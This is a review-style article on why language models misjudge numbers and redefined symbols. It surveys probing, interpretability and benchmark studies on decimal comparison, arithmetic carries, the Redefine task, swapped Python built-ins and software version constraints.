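Marjieh and colleagues left reasoning models for future work, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the similarity or test-tube tasks with such models since. In the closest recent test, *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues asked eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, to find the largest or smallest number in a list, sort numbers, and choose the interval that contains a given number. The questions included decimals and numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all the models had perfect accuracy, with or without long reasoning, and the researchers call these tasks "effectively solved". Multiplication and division still needed thousands of tokens of reasoning.

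This makes it unlikely that a text-like bias often leads current models to misjudge size when the question is clearly about numbers. But the questions weren't designed to set shared digits against closeness in value, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

Reasoning may also help less with this kind of problem than with calculation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* compared Gemini 3 at its minimal and high reasoning settings on numbers longer than the usual test range. More reasoning raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points on tasks that mainly involve carrying out a procedure, such as arithmetic, but by about 9 points on tasks that depend more on how the model represents a number, such as comparing sizes and converting formats. However, accuracy on the second group started higher, which left less room for improvement. A more direct check would be to give the same model the test-tube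 task twice, having it answer once immediately and once after reasoning.

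## Models that encode the right comparison and answer wrongly

If a model answers wrongly because a wrong reading outweighs the right one, traces of the right answer should remain inside it. Researchers have found such traces in several models. But they have also found them on questions where the symbols have only one ordinary meaning, which weakens the traces as evidence for competing readings.

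### Numbers in mixed notation

The clearest case is in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, by Fengting Yuchi, Li Du and Jason Eisner. They asked models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The answer is 580, since 5.7 × 10² equals 570.

The researchers gave seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters one worked example and then tested them on 1,600 questions. For each model, they also trained a linear probe to predict the larger number from the activations at the last token of the question. They later fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 8,000 questions of the same kind.

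| Model | Correct answers | Probe accuracy | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% | 96.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 97.38% | 84.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 95.62% | 86.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 94.81% | 96.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44% | 93.50% | 87.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 98.44% | 94.44% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00% | 96.44% | 95.69% |

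Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model that answers without a reasoning phase, got 94.19%. Its activations are not public, so no one outside OpenAI can train a probe on them.

A model's activations can contain the right comparison between 5.7 × 10² and 580 even when its answer is wrong, although neither number has a competing everyday reading as a date, a verse or a software version. The competing-readings hypothesis predicts the same pattern for 9.11 and 9.8. Finding this pattern for decimals would therefore do little to support the hypothesis, although failing to find it would count somewhat against it.

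A model that ignores "× 10²" and compares 5.7 with 580 would be combining the parts of one notation badly rather than choosing between two notations, so this is an error of "reading" only in a loose sense. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found something similar with units in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m but has the larger numeral.

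Sasaki and colleagues tested what best predicted Qwen3-4B's preferences between metric lengths. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in preferences. Two crude cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%. Changing the model's activations along directions linked to these cues also shifted its answers more than changing them along the alternative directions. Reliance on similar cues could explain errors with scientific notation, where the exponent acts like the unit, but they did not test that.

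### How much of the gap comes from the test

The gap between answers and probes in the mixed-notation test comes partly from how Yuchi and colleagues measured it. When they swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama-2 switched from choosing the second number to choosing the first, and Mistral showed a weaker version of the same effect. Llama-2 was copying the answer's position in the example, so its score of 50.81% is very little evidence of whether it could compare the numbers.

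Every model improved when given up to five examples whose answers alternated between the two positions. Even then, the small models did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75% to 85% of those comparisons right.

The probes also read activations from a prompt with no worked example, while the wrong answers came from runs that included one. The example may have disturbed the comparison itself in those runs, and only probing them could rule this out.

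Another difference is that each probe learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while each model saw one. Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 questions raised their average from 57.33% to 91.61%, compared with 96.4% for the probes. This shrinks the gap from 39 points to about 5, and Llama 3.1 8B then does better than its probe.

The fine-tuning changed only some of the attention weights and left the MLPs alone. This fits the idea that the models already computed the comparison and only had to learn to pass it on to the answer, but doesn't prove it, because changing attention also changes the input to later MLPs.

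In another version of the fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model and a probe together:

total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The second term rewards the model for making the comparison easy to read from a late layer. With it, average accuracy rose again, from 91.61% to 94.83%, removing 38% of the remaining errors. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, falling from 96.44% to 95.81%, a difference of only ten questions. The paper concludes that better internal representations lead to better answers. This is plausible for most of the models, though the extra term also gives the model a second training signal about which number is larger.

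### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

To check whether their probes, rather than the models, were comparing the numbers, Yuchi and colleagues trained other probes to estimate each number's size and then compared the estimates. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, this method was no better than chance. The probe trained directly on the comparison did much better in four of the seven models, which suggests that those four had compared the numbers to some extent.

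They did not test whether changing the activations changed the answers, so the models may not have used the information the probes found. *Decodability is Not Causality* measured how much what a probe finds can differ from what the model uses, with a probe for true and false statements on Gemma 2 9B. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model reversed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

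For simpler comparisons there is now good evidence of what a model does use. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-7B finds the larger of two two-digit numbers:

1. By layer 13, the model encodes the size of each number along a single direction, at that number's own position in the text.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second.
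3. A dozen neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the two sizes. Some of them respond only to numbers in a certain range, and others combine their results.
4. The model stores which position holds the larger number and uses this to write the answer.

Copying activations from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3. The activations therefore carried the information that the first number was larger, not the number 60. Moving the activations along the size directions also changed the answers predictably.

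The same method could show where a decimal comparison goes wrong. If 9.11 lies further along the size direction than 9.8, the model has already encoded the wrong order, as it would if it read them as version numbers. If 9.8 lies further along and the model still answers 9.11, the error occurs in a later step. No one has reported this test, and the method would need some adapting because a decimal's digits span several tokens.

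### Whether the last layer spoils the answer

Singhvi found that Gemma 2 2B's tendency to answer "Yes" to decimal comparisons arises in its last layers. To read off an answer at each layer, Singhvi projected the layer's activations onto the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the model's output. Accuracy peaked at 80% to 90% around layer 23, then dropped close to chance for decimals at layer 25, the final layer.

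Replacing the last layer's MLP output with the previous layer's improved accuracy a lot. So did switching off 50 of the last layer's 9,216 neurons, even on questions that weren't used to choose those neurons.

These results show that the last layer contributes to the errors, but Singhvi's word for its effect, "corrupts", may be too strong. Suppose the score for "Yes" exceeds the score for "No" by 3 when the correct answer is yes and by 1 when it is no. The model then always answers "Yes", although the difference between its scores separates the two cases perfectly. Subtracting 2 from every "Yes" score would make every answer correct.

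Something like this probably happens in Gemma. Singhvi found that true and false comparisons still formed separate groups in the last layer, and that accuracy peaked where the preference for "Yes" had fallen almost to zero. The last layer may add to the "Yes" score without destroying information about the numbers. An easy check would be to subtract a constant, chosen on a separate set of questions, from that score.

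In either case, the error comes from a bias towards "Yes", not from misreading decimals. This explanation may not apply to Llama. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* repaired Llama's error on 9.8 and 9.11 by patching layer 10 of 32.

Late layers also seem to cause errors in counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) asked 12 open models how often a letter occurs in a word, with the answer always one, two or three. Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Probes at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, but the final layers pushed the models towards a default answer, which was "1" for Qwen2.5-3B.

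Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was among the 12 models, which adds to the doubt about whether rupees caused its wrong count for "berry".

The evidence for late suppression is weaker than it looks, because Datta and colleagues measured it only on questions that the model got wrong. On those questions, the wrong answer must end up ahead of the right one, so some late rise in its lead is guaranteed. Patching gives some independent support, though mainly from one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B.

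*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports another error that arises in a late layer. Llama 3.2 1B answers 8 when asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", although a probe predicts the count almost perfectly. The MLP in layer 14 changes the leading answer from 12 to 8. Setting its output to zero didn't produce 10 for any of the list lengths tested, so finding the component that writes a wrong answer doesn't necessarily provide a way to correct it.

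Layout mattered here too. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 when spaces separated the words and 10 when commas did. A model can therefore be highly sensitive to layout even without a second reading of the symbols.

Venkatesh's claim that the model encodes the right count needs one more check. In these prompts, each extra "apple" makes the text one token longer, so the probe could have learned the prompt's length instead of the count. Lists with the same total length but different numbers of apples would show which one the probe tracks.

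### Number representations that models share

For whole numbers below 1,000, it seems unlikely that models make these mistakes because they encode the numbers themselves badly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight encoded numbers as a combination of waves, with the same 63 most prominent frequencies. The circles that Levy and Geva used to read single digits are one such wave, which repeats every ten numbers.

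Probes that look for waves, trained on recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematics problems, usually recovered a number with over 90% accuracy. A probe trained on this mixture also worked on plain arithmetic. The "11" in 9.11 therefore probably has much the same basic encoding whether it means a day, a release or eleven hundredths. If so, the model must represent the choice between those readings somewhere else, for example in how it relates the 11 to the 9.

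The study also looked for correct results behind wrong answers in Llama 3.2 3B:

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers where a probe found the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% |

These percentages need careful reading because a right result counted as found if the probe on any layer produced it, which gave the probes many chances. The subtraction figure also covers only the 0.2% of questions that the model got wrong. In multiplication, the probes failed to find the result for 26.1% of the answers that the model got right, so a missing result doesn't show that the model lacked it.

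The division figures are the strangest, because the model encodes nearly every quotient but writes almost none of them. It may have been giving a different kind of answer, such as a decimal where the probe's target was a whole number. This is a guess, but reading some of the wrong answers would show whether it is right.

Štefánik and colleagues then removed single layers that seemed to break correct results. This raised accuracy in four of six attempts, including one that raised multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. They also pushed activations towards the encoding of the right result, which corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. This shows that later layers can use a result encoded in that form, but the researchers had to supply the right answer to make these corrections.

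Some errors do begin in the encoding. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that numbers whose initial vectors fit the wave pattern poorly accounted for some arithmetic mistakes, and that moving those vectors closer to the pattern improved accuracy. None of this work covers decimals, where the model must also work out each digit's place value.

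### Carrying and alignment errors in addition

Long addition gives models nothing to misread, and they still make systematic mistakes. In their study of long addition, published in February 2026, Bie and colleagues gave each model 10,000 sums and looked for two kinds of error:

- **Misalignment:** the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For 555555 + 123456, the right answer is 679011. Moving the second number one place to the left gives 1790115.
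- **Failed carry:** the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or doesn't carry when it adds up to 10.

Together, these categories explain 87.9% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those made by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's errors were mostly failed carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. Wrong answers would rarely fit these categories by chance. Bie and colleagues estimate that a random answer would pass as a misalignment about 0.002% of the time, and that a random wrong digit would fit the carry rule about 2% of the time. Still, the categories describe the wrong answers, not what happened inside the models.

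Carries failed roughly independently of one another. If a model fails on each borderline column with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a hypothetical p of 2% and 15 such columns, it would get about 74% of the sums right. A model can therefore encode the rule for carrying, apply it correctly nearly every time and still often get a long sum wrong.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest why the borderline columns are hard. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to estimate the carry before it has written the digits to the right. They describe the estimate as a continuous quantity:

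Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The correct carry is the whole part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so for the hundreds digit Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. A small error in the estimate would not change this digit. But if Φ were 1.98, an estimate 0.03 too high would round down to 2 instead of 1, making the digit one too high.

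Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, as the account predicts. Probes on the same activation could recover both the correct digit and the wrong digit that the model wrote. So an activation can encode two answers without two readings of the symbols, because a noisy estimate near a threshold can produce both.

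This account doesn't extend to all arithmetic. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. In small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end of the answer usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digits.

The alignment errors are the most relevant to decimals, since lining up 9.11 and 9.8 from the right also gives the wrong order. A competing reading could cause that misalignment, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also misaligned plain whole numbers, which have no competing notation. Adding a unit such as metres would help separate the two causes. It should make the error much rarer if the model is reading the decimals as version numbers, but make much less difference if it is only misaligning the digits.

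## Symbols redefined in the prompt

When a model makes an error with 9.11, researchers have to infer which wrong reading caused it, if any. They can avoid this problem by giving a familiar symbol a new meaning in the prompt. The new and usual meanings then give different answers, so a wrong answer is much better evidence of which reading the model used.

### The Redefine task

The best-known test of this kind is Redefine, a set of 1,244 questions by Xudong Shen. It was one of 11 winners among 99 submissions to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The answer is 4 under the new definition and 3 under the usual one.

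The model doesn't write an answer. Researchers look up the probabilities it gives to the two options, p(4) and p(3), and ignore everything else it might have written:

P(4) = p(4) / (p(4) + p(3))

In an invented example, a model gives "4" a probability of 6% and "3" 24%, with the other 70% spread over other continuations. Between the two answers, P(4) is 0.06/0.30 = 20%, so the model has chosen wrongly. Over the whole set, guessing would give 50% accuracy and always using the usual meanings would give 0%.

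In every series of models tested, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models scored above 50%, while the largest scored 50% or lower in more than half of the series. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

It's odd that the smallest models did best, since they are usually poor at following instructions. Another item, a worked example in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), suggests a reason. The model must treat 998+109 as text, without doing any computation, and give the first digit. The answer is 9 as text but 1 if the model computes the sum, 1,107. A model that can't add has little reason to choose 1, and it may choose 9 only because 9 is in the question.

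Some of the decline may therefore come from larger models being better at the usual reading, rather than worse at applying the new one. This would fit the competing-readings hypothesis, since a model has to learn the usual reading before that reading can interfere with the new one.

The decline also wasn't universal. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, which are small open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found no significant effect of size on Redefine. The two largest did seem to get worse during training.

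### Larger models and worked examples

Wei and colleagues repeated the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original tests. Six of the eleven tasks, but not Redefine, became U-shaped, meaning that accuracy fell as model size increased and then rose again.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
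|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| With one worked example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| With one example that includes reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A single worked example raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 points. The example came from a different question, so it showed that the model should use the new definition but didn't supply the next answer. The largest model could therefore apply many definitions that it had ignored without the example. The competing-readings hypothesis predicts this effect from a cue. The smallest model got worse with the example, so a clearer format alone doesn't explain the largest model's gain.

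Even with the example, the largest model got 31% of the questions wrong, about as many as the smaller ones. An early version of the paper reported that accuracy still fell with size in this condition, but an error in the released dataset caused that result.

The last row is harder to compare with the others because the models wrote out their answers, so guessing would no longer score 50%. Wei and colleagues also ran the same fixed example without the reasoning. Compared with that, reasoning helped only the largest model, by about 6 points.

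*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) later also found that larger models did worse when prompts redefined physical and mathematical constants and units of measure. The larger models were also more confident in their wrong answers. Some prompts give a constant a new value, while others swap two constants, such as π and φ. A swap could be harder because the model has already learned values for both symbols.

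### Swapped names in Python

Python lets programmers redefine its built-in functions. Normally, `len` returns an object's length and `print` displays an object. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two functions, so the correct way to display the length of `x` becomes `len(print(x))`.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a swap of this kind before each of 1,000 functions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then compared the probabilities that language models assigned to two versions of each function's code: the original, which the swap makes wrong, and one that uses the swapped names correctly.

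Every model always gave the wrong version a higher probability than the correct one. The gap grew with model size in Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 families, but stayed mostly flat in CodeGen, a family trained to write programs. When the researchers showed chat models both versions and asked them to choose, Anthropic's models were right 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%.

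These scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models clearly followed the usual meaning. However, a model that didn't understand the swap line at all would also score 0%, so the result doesn't show that the models could have reached the right reading. In a few longer conversations, ChatGPT and GPT-4 still failed after the researchers hinted at the solution, which makes it more plausible that they didn't understand the swap.

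The models may also have seen the original functions in training. This is a problem because a model that had memorised a function would prefer the original version regardless of how it interpreted the swap. Testing with newly written functions would avoid this.

*Code over Words* (2026) seems to show the opposite, because writing rules as code helped. It tested how Llama 3 models handled games with changed rules. When the rules were in ordinary language, the 70-billion-parameter model relied on usual meanings more than the 8-billion-parameter model did, scoring −0.18 on a scale where lower scores mean more reliance on them. When the same kind of rules were written as variable assignments, the larger model scored +0.29.

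The two findings are probably compatible. A variable in a program can stand for almost anything, so writing a rule as code may weaken a word's everyday associations. But `len` and `print` have standard meanings in Python, so writing a rule as code can't weaken those meanings in the same way.

### Current models

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) reports results for newer models on all 1,244 Redefine questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

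Wu and Xiao also removed the redefinitions and asked the questions again. Both GPT models then used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. The models can therefore answer the same question under either reading, depending on the prompt.

The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. But a model that had only memorised the answers would probably not switch back when the redefinition was removed. The results also don't show whether the improvement came from larger models, better training in following instructions or something else.

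The problem remains in some current models. DeepSeek made about 460 errors, and its accuracy was below that of the smallest PaLM model in 2022, although the comparison is rough because the test methods differed.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to bring the old trend back. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, let reasoning models reason for longer on the Prize tasks and found little sign that accuracy fell. They found clear cases of longer reasoning hurting accuracy only on new tasks they designed, such as ones with distracting details.

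Supplying a definition doesn't always correct a model on more realistic tasks. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), which studied models that label texts by category, found that most errors persisted after the researchers added matching definitions and examples, and that larger models weren't consistently easier to correct. Those errors could have many causes besides a competing meaning, such as texts that are hard to classify.

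### Thirty logic questions

A smaller study looked at redefined operators in Boolean algebra, where every variable is either 0 or 1. A + B normally means "A or B", AB means "A and B", and A′ means "not A". *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 questions about logic and circuits. Only seven of the questions redefined an operator or component. Claude and ChatGPT each got one of these wrong (85.7% correct), and Gemini got two wrong (71.4%).

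One question sets AB = A + B as a custom operator and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. With the usual meaning, the answer is B:

AB + A′B = (A + A′)B = B

With the new meaning, AB becomes A + B and A′B becomes A′ + B:

(A + B) + (A′ + B) = A + A′ + B = 1

The answers differ whenever B is 0:

| A | B | Usual meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
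| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claude applied the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini answered B. Those two models may have returned to the usual meaning, but B is also correct if AB = A + B is read as an equation rather than a new definition, because the equation holds only when A and B are equal. The phrase "custom operator" would make this reading unlikely, if the models saw it. The wording "Let XY mean X or Y, for any X and Y" would rule it out.

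### Whether reverting is the main error

Thota and colleagues conclude that returning to a symbol's usual meaning, which they call semantic override, was the most common error in all three models. Their figures don't support this well. Overall accuracy of 90%, 90% and 80% implies 3, 3 and 6 errors, and they classify a third of each model's errors as semantic override, which makes four cases in total. For Gemini, semantic override ties with another category, in which a model assumes something the question doesn't specify.

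Their list of individual errors shows yet another pattern. The table below omits one question on which they marked all three models partly correct.

| Model | Errors in the list | Returned to the usual meaning | Assumed something unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 1 | 3 |

By this count, unstated assumptions were more common, with seven cases against three. Six of the seven come from two questions about flip-flops, circuits that store a single bit. One question asks for the output after a clock signal without specifying which part of the signal triggers the circuit. All three models gave the standard textbook answer, and Thota and colleagues marked them wrong for not mentioning the missing detail.

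The models relied on convention in those cases, but the prompts contained no new definition. Filling a gap with the standard assumption is often reasonable, so these errors are weak evidence that a symbol's usual meaning can override a definition stated in the prompt.

Claude's one case of semantic override is also questionable. The prompt describes a "NAND" gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. This is how an AND gate works, whereas a real NAND gate outputs 0 in that case. Claude rejected the description and used the standard rule for NAND.

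Claude's answer disputed the new meaning rather than ignoring it. An engineer might want a model to point out such a contradiction, since the label could be a mistake. Another question in the benchmark told the models to assume that A + A′ = 0, which contradicts Boolean algebra, and Claude and ChatGPT got credit for rejecting the premise.

As a simple check, researchers could call the component "gate X" and keep the rule the same. If Claude then applied the rule correctly, the name NAND would be the source of the problem. Researchers could also ask for the output "according to the definition above". If the model still gave the standard NAND output without comment, it would be reverting to the usual meaning rather than objecting to the label.

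Without the NAND case, the clearest evidence of reverting is two listed answers, both to the AB question. The study shows that fairly recent models can revert, but it is too small to show how often they do.

### One sentence can undo a definition

A new definition can also lose its effect partway through a prompt. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 870 word pairs made from 30 common words. Its example is an instruction to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", followed by an unfinished sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray.

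On average across all the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. But when the researchers added a sentence that used "mouse" normally, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, "mouse" became the more likely word again.

The added sentence had little effect without a redefinition, so the reversal probably wasn't just a tendency to repeat a recent word, although Goworek and Dubossarsky don't rule this out. The reversal fits the idea that a definition adds weight to one reading without removing the other.

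The test may not directly measure whether the model follows the instruction. The instruction covers how to interpret "letter", but the model has to choose which word to write. A person who agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" might still write "mouse". A question about the meaning of a sentence containing "letter" would be a more direct test.

### When the definition is missing

Wu and Xiao's main experiments deal with a common practical problem, in which a model is given part of a document but not the part that defines a word. They wrote vocabularies for an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions without supplying the definitions. The table shows the error rates.

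| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The invented words are a useful control because they have no usual meaning to compete with the assigned one. DeepSeek's error rate was 19 points higher on common words with new meanings than on invented words, and GPT-6 Astra's was 24 points higher. If missing information were the only problem, the models should have done about equally well on both. Some of the gap could come from differences between the questions, since each kind of word had its own set.

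These errors don't fully fit the competing-readings hypothesis, because the model lacks the definition it needs. But they do show that a model can answer worse when a symbol has a familiar meaning than when it has none.

Supplying the original definitions raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97% on a larger set of 761 questions. Asking DeepSeek to explain the word itself first barely helped, fixing 86 errors but introducing 79 new ones. Asking again didn't help much either. For 93 of its 229 original errors, DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For common words with new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

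The same thing happens with real contracts. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list, and the distributor must report any unauthorised use of them. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that the distributor must also report misuse of a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly when given the definition.

Definitions helped less with contracts overall. Across 1,500 questions, they fixed 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faults in the questions, which a language model drafted. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from the study's four collections and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. Most of the 27 were chosen because two other models had disagreed about them.

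## Version numbers, dates and decimal separators

Reading 9.11 and 9.8 as version numbers makes 9.11 larger, which is wrong for decimals but right for software versions. A model that treats every point as a decimal point should therefore make mistakes when comparing versions. In a small test, Liang found one such case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 over 9.11 as the bigger version.

### Version constraints

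Most programs rely on packages that other people maintain, and a programmer has to state which versions are acceptable. The constraint `>=2.0, <3`, for example, allows anything from 2.0 up to but not including 3. Chen and Liu (2026), in *SemVerBench*, asked six models whether a given version satisfies a given constraint.

Chen and Liu's 240 questions cover three package systems equally: npm for JavaScript, Cargo for Rust, and Python's version rules, PEP 440. A quarter of the questions came from the systems' own test suites. Claude, GPT and Gemini models generated the rest and were instructed to make them difficult. Two independent programs computed each answer, and Chen and Liu kept only the questions for which the two results matched.

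| Model | Question alone | With the relevant rule | With instructions to work in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% | 100% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.2% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.4% | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 92% | 82% |

A model that always answered "no" would score 57.1%. The six models scored 93% to 99% on questions from the official test suites, so the overall figures probably overstate how often they fail on ordinary constraints. However, those suites are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

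Most of the errors came from three misreadings. One concerns incomplete version numbers. Suppose a Cargo constraint is `>1` and the installed version is 1.0.5:

1. The constraint gives only the first part of a version number, 1.
2. Cargo takes this to exclude every version that starts with 1, so `>1` means `>=2.0.0`.
3. 1.0.5 comes before 2.0.0, so it doesn't satisfy the constraint.

The models tended to fill in zeros instead, turning `>1` into `>1.0.0`, which 1.0.5 does satisfy. On Cargo questions about this rule, all six scored between 59% and 63%, hardly better than the 56% from always giving the more common answer. On npm questions about the same rule, every model scored exactly 80%.

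Models can also misread version patterns. In Python, `==2.0.*` accepts any version in the 2.0 series, including plain 2, which Python pads to 2.0. Chen and Liu wrote 26 extra questions in which the version was shorter than the pattern or had a "post" label, and the correct answer was always yes. GPT-5.1 got all 26 wrong, Opus got all 26 right, and Sonnet got 25 right.

The remaining misreading also comes from the "post" label, which marks a small correction to a finished release. Version 1.0.0.post1 comes after 1.0.0, but under Python's rules it doesn't satisfy `>1.0.0`. Models often answer that it does. They scored between 60% and 84% on this rule, below the 91% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

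### Missing rules, unused rules and decimal readings

None of these errors looks like a decimal reading. The table shows how each possible cause would affect the answer.

| Question | Correct answer | If the model reads decimals | If the model lacks the special rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 1.10.0 satisfy `>=1.9.0`? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does 1.0.5 satisfy `>1` in Cargo? | No | Unclear, since 1.0.5 isn't a decimal | Yes |
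| Does 2 satisfy `==2.0.*` in Python? | Yes | Yes | No |

GPT-5.1's errors on patterns are the opposite of what a decimal reading would produce, because 2 and 2.0 are equal as decimals. A pair such as 1.10.0 and 1.9.0 would be the clearest test of a decimal reading. Chen and Liu give no separate score for such pairs, but the models got 92% to 100% of comparisons right when no special rule was needed. Questions like the first one in the table would also be worth adding to the Llama 3.1 experiment that switched off version-related neurons. If the model uses those neurons to read numbers as versions, switching them off should make it worse at these questions.

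The errors may still come from competing readings, but of the `>` sign rather than the digits. Python, unlike Cargo, accepts 1.0.5 for `>1`, so a model could be applying Python's rule to a Rust package. It could also be giving `>` its everyday meaning of "comes after", much as some models kept the usual meaning of a redefined operator. That would also explain the errors with "post" labels.

Adding the relevant rule to the prompt corrected most errors, while telling the models to work through the problem in steps hardly helped. Chen and Liu think the models probably knew the rules but didn't use them, though they acknowledge that the prompt may have taught the models the rules. Only the first explanation would fit the competing-readings hypothesis.

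The main evidence for unused knowledge comes from hints on 61 of the hardest questions. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% with a mild hint that gave the correct answer and to 74% with one that gave the wrong answer, so Sonnet wasn't just following the hints. But GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 39% to 56% with correct hints and to 57% with wrong ones, and GPT-4o also did slightly better with wrong hints than with correct ones. For those two models, the results are no evidence of unused knowledge of the rules.

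A better test, which Chen and Liu leave for later work, would be to ask a model to state the rule without help. If the model correctly explains what `>1` means in Cargo but still accepts 1.0.5, it has learned the rule but isn't applying it. If it can't explain the rule, the model probably needs to be taught it. Researchers could also cue the model by mentioning that Cargo has a special rule for incomplete version numbers, without stating the rule.

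In practice, an easier solution is to let the models call the official version checker. When they could do so, they scored 99% or 100%. Only 2 of 1,440 responses gave the wrong answer after the model received the correct result from the checker.

### When commas and points swap roles

Britain and the United States write 922,436.38 where much of Europe and Latin America write 922.436,38. The comma and the point can each mark either decimals or thousands, and confusing the two can change a value a thousandfold.

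In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 336 arithmetic problems, each in six number formats. They used a regression to estimate how much each format affected the odds of a correct answer, accounting for differences between models and problems. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), and a coefficient of b multiplies them by e^b.

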